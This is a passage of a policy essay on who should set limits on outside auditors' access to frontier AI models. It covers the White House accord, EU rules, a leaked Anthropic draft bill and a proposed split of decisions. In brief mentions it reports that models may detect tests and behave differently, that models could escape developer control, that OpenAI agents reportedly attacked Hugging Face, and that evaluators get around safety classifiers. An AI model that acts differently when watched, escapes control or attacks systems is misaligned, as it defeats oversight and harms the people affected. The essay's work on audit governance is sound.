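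It treats the 2026 order as a legitimate policy judgement about how much alteration of published figures is acceptable. This is generous to the Department of Commerce. If the department had been concerned only with alteration, it could have set a maximum error and let statisticians choose the method. Instead, it banned noise in every product, and so made the technical decision about method as well.

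Both mistakes are possible when setting limits on AI auditors' access. An engineer who sets a query limit of 3,000 may treat it as a security setting, although it also determines which dangers an auditor can find. A legislature could require full access to a model's internals with no risk to its weights, which no current method can guarantee.

### The developer or the auditor

A developer knows its systems best, including which details would help a thief, and it suffers directly if an auditor leaks them. It can also adjust access to each new model faster than a regulator can. It has some reason to give auditors generous access, because outside testers may find faults that its staff missed and a credible audit reassures customers.

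The main objection is that much of an audit's benefit goes to other people. *Suboptimal Provision of Privacy and Statistical Accuracy When They are Public Goods* (Abowd, Schmutte and colleagues, 2019) models a private company that pays people for the use of their data and sells statistics made from it. The company provides only as much accuracy as the customer who values it most will pay for. Everyone else uses the statistics for free, so the company provides less accuracy, and more privacy protection, than would be best for society.

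AI developers don't sell audits, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. The reasoning still holds, because a developer bears most of the risk and trouble of an audit while the public shares the benefit. Developers are therefore likely to allow less access than would be best for the public. Charnock and colleagues note, for example, that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

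Letting auditors set the limits would correct this bias but introduce another. Auditors know what evidence a test needs, and they can refuse to draw conclusions without it. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, already calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". But more access makes an auditor's work easier, while the developer and the public bear most of the harm from a leak. An auditor with several clients may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Auditors are therefore better placed to say what a test requires than to decide whether the result is worth the risk.

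### What the White House accord leaves to the companies

Governments could set the limits instead. So far, the US government has mostly asked the companies to do it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
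2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

In early December, the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with the White House on the first deadlines. They have to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to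 ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

Auditors could start work a month before the companies settle the standards that the controls should meet. If an auditor's contract limits what it can see, the later standards may not help much.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might even assess controls it helped to design, or accept a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these matters undefined. In practice, it has so far made outside audits expected while leaving developers to negotiate their terms.

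### A government department with legal powers

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU, or to judge compliance when the documents it has obtained are insufficient. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and may request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including access to its source code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

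These powers address the complaint that evaluators depend on a company's goodwill, but they apply only to evaluations by the Commission or experts it appoints. For ordinary outside evaluations, the EU relies on a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories promise "appropriate" access. Under the code, this may mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes, but the access that each would involve isn't described. Charnock and colleagues match the three phrases to their three Access Levels. A developer and an evaluator could therefore both cite the code while disagreeing widely about how much access is appropriate.

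The dispute extends beyond Europe's lawyers. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* summarises a May 2026 meeting of about 40 people from AI companies, evaluators, security bodies and policy institutions. The participants found no shared working definition of access, risk or suitable safeguards. They also thought earlier kinds of access were no longer enough, partly because models may detect a test and behave differently.

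A department can compare several developers, draw on secret intelligence about attackers and answer to elected leaders. But it also has its own interests. Abowd and Schmutte recall that during the Second World War the Census Bureau gave the Army small-area data, which the Army used to intern Japanese Americans. The Bureau also gave the Secret Service individual records of Japanese Americans in Washington, DC. A department with deep access to AI systems might likewise want to use their dangerous capabilities as well as assess them. Its policy can also change suddenly, as the Commerce Department's ban on noise showed.

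### Legislatures and courts

A law is harder to reverse, and lawmakers have the strongest democratic claim to settle questions of values. They can also compel developers to cooperate and protect auditors from retaliation. They are less suited to setting details. A law that fixed the number of queries would soon be out of date, but leaving the details to others might achieve nothing. The Data Foundation gives an example from statistics, where Congress told the White House budget office to issue standards for grading how sensitive each data product is, with public risk assessments. As of July 2026, the office had not issued them.

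Lawmakers also depend on drafts from interested parties. Anthropic circulated a confidential draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and periodically examine developers and their most advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

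The rule on payment prevents the crudest form of bribery, but a developer could still reward a lenient evaluator with next year's contract. A public body could reduce this problem by assigning evaluators and collecting the fees.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the draft would let a judge in Washington halt a model only if it posed an imminent, catastrophic risk. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

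This makes the limits on access even more important, because a developer that sets them can influence the verdict long before a case reaches court. Suppose a model can help to make a biological weapon, but only after a little fine-tuning. If the developer doesn't let the evaluator fine-tune it, the evaluator can't demonstrate the danger, and the government has much less evidence to show a judge.

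Safety advocates criticized the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argues that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Anthropic describes its proposals as sensible policies it had been advocating since June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that after the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

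Courts are better suited to hearing appeals about an auditor's access than to setting routine limits on it. Judges are good at hearing both sides, examining secrets in private and forcing a reluctant party to comply. The copyright suits gave outsiders access to training data that no developer had offered voluntarily. But a court usually waits for someone who has been harmed to sue, and the census cases show that a dispute can run for years without any judge deciding the main question. An auditor with three weeks before a model's release can't wait that long.

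### Regulators who vet researchers

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator rather than the company makes the first decision about researchers' access. The article covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since 29 October 2025, researchers who want to study the risks these services pose to society have been able to apply for data that is not public. The regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform is based, vets the applicants and decides whether to order access.

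Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must also show that they need the data and can keep it secure, and promise to publish their results free of charge. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that access would create a serious security weakness or expose confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It also has to suggest another way to provide what the researchers need. The regulator then decides.

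Under this procedure, a company can't refuse access because it expects a bad result, and if it objects, it has to propose an alternative. AI auditors lack these protections. If Facebook had faced such a rule in 2018, researchers could have gone to a regulator when the data looked wrong, though someone would still have had to notice that users were missing from the data.

The article would need changes for AI audits because it covers data from large online services, not unreleased models or internal safety tests. Its requirement that researchers be independent of commercial interests could exclude auditing companies. Academic researchers can also usually wait longer for access than auditors who must finish before a model's release. Ireland's regulator may also have to handle requests about many of the largest platforms, because their European headquarters are there.

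### A body with several interests represented

An independent body could include both people who gain from audits and people who might be harmed by leaks. Its members might represent developers, auditors, security agencies, privacy groups and outside scientists. The economic theory supports this, because the best limit depends on everyone's gains and losses, and a negotiation between one developer and one auditor leaves out most of the people affected.

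Another reason to include scientists from outside the industry, according to Cotra, is that they have much less to gain from rapid development than a company's employees do, but a catastrophic loss of control over AI would harm them like anyone else. Cotra expects standards written with their help to strike a different balance between safety and speed.

A body with many members can still reach an unfair result. One that simply counted complaints about the census would have raised epsilon, just as the Bureau's committee did. Privacy and public safety would each need a member with staff and a budget, because the people with a stake in them are numerous and poorly organised. It also matters who appoints the members, because if a minister can replace them all, the body is little more independent than a department.

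### How much evidence should be public?

These candidates would also have to decide what an auditor may publish. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can. She thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of them are too vague to prove or disprove. In her view, investigators should therefore work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risks and looking for evidence.

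One practical reason to publish evidence is that companies could learn safety methods from one another. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share such details in private, so they rely mainly on public documents, which often describe methods too generally to copy.

Developers object that some evidence would help rivals or attackers, and Charnock and colleagues agree that it can. Attackers may learn how to get around a safety classifier from a report on how an evaluator did it, and competitors may use details of training to copy expensive work. Anthropic cited the risk of helping competitors for most of its redactions to METR's November assessment.

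Cotra's best practical argument and the developers' objection can apply to the same paragraph. A description of how a company trains a model to behave well could spread a safety method and also help a competitor build a stronger model. A general preference for openness or secrecy can't settle such cases.

The two sides are closer on many other cases. METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents explained its methods but left out its prompts and code, and Cotra considers the report fairly open. Few people would publish working instructions for a weapon, and embarrassment is not a good reason for a company to hide how many tests a model failed. For much of the information between these extremes, it may be enough to publish a range instead of an exact figure, or to delay publication. Many trade secrets lose their value within a year or two, so a paragraph that would help a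 competitor today could be harmless later.

### One way to divide the decisions

No candidate is suited to every decision, so a country could divide the decisions among several. The following arrangement is one option, which borrows from the census, Article 40 and the court inspections, though no country uses all of it.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What is protected, and what auditors are entitled to | Legislature |
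| Numerical limits, such as queries, days of access or epsilon | Independent body with several interests represented |
| What each limit would reveal and conceal | Technical staff of that body |
| Which tests to run within the limits | Auditor |
| What may leave the developer's systems | Reviewer whom neither side employs |
| Appeals | Technical panel within days, then a court |

The legislature would list the protected categories, such as personal data, model weights, dangerous instructions and specific trade secrets. The list would have to be closed, so that a developer could not add categories such as information that would damage its reputation. The independent body would set the numerical limits after its technical staff had published the effects of each option, for example how likely an auditor with 3,000 queries would be to see a rare behaviour. This separates the value judgement from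 the calculation, as the Data Foundation recommends, and lets outsiders check both.

Every limit would also have an end date. Abowd and Schmutte note that the Census Bureau releases complete census forms after 72 years, which implies that the balance between privacy and access changes over time. For AI, limits on queries and access might lapse after a year or when the developer builds a much more capable model, whichever comes first. Redactions for trade secrets could last 18 months unless the developer justified an extension. Limits on personal data and weapon instructions would need to last far longer, because neither becomes harmless when a newer model appears.

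Suppose an auditor wants 30,000 answers from a version of a model without safeguards, and the raw reasoning behind them. The developer offers 3,000 answers and no reasoning. If the independent body has set a limit of 100,000 answers for approved auditors, the auditor is entitled to all 30,000. The developer appeals against showing the reasoning, since a competitor could use it to copy the model. Within a week, the panel rules that the auditor may read the reasoning on the developer's computers but not take it away.

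The auditor finds three dangerous answers, one of which explains how to make a toxin. The reviewer removes the instructions from the auditor's report but leaves in the number of answers and the type of request that produced them. The developer complains that customers will misunderstand the number. Potential misunderstanding isn't a protected category, so the number stays, and the developer can publish its own explanation beside it.

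The arrangement has drawbacks. The reviewer and the panel would see some of the most sensitive material in the industry, which would make them targets for attackers and recruiters. The independent body might give in to whoever lobbied hardest. Small developers might struggle to afford the process, so the rules might have to apply only to the most capable models. The full arrangement would also require a law, although companies could adopt parts of it by contract. For example, the six companies that signed the White House accord could name an outside reviewer and set end dates for redactions in the agreements they sign with their auditors this month.
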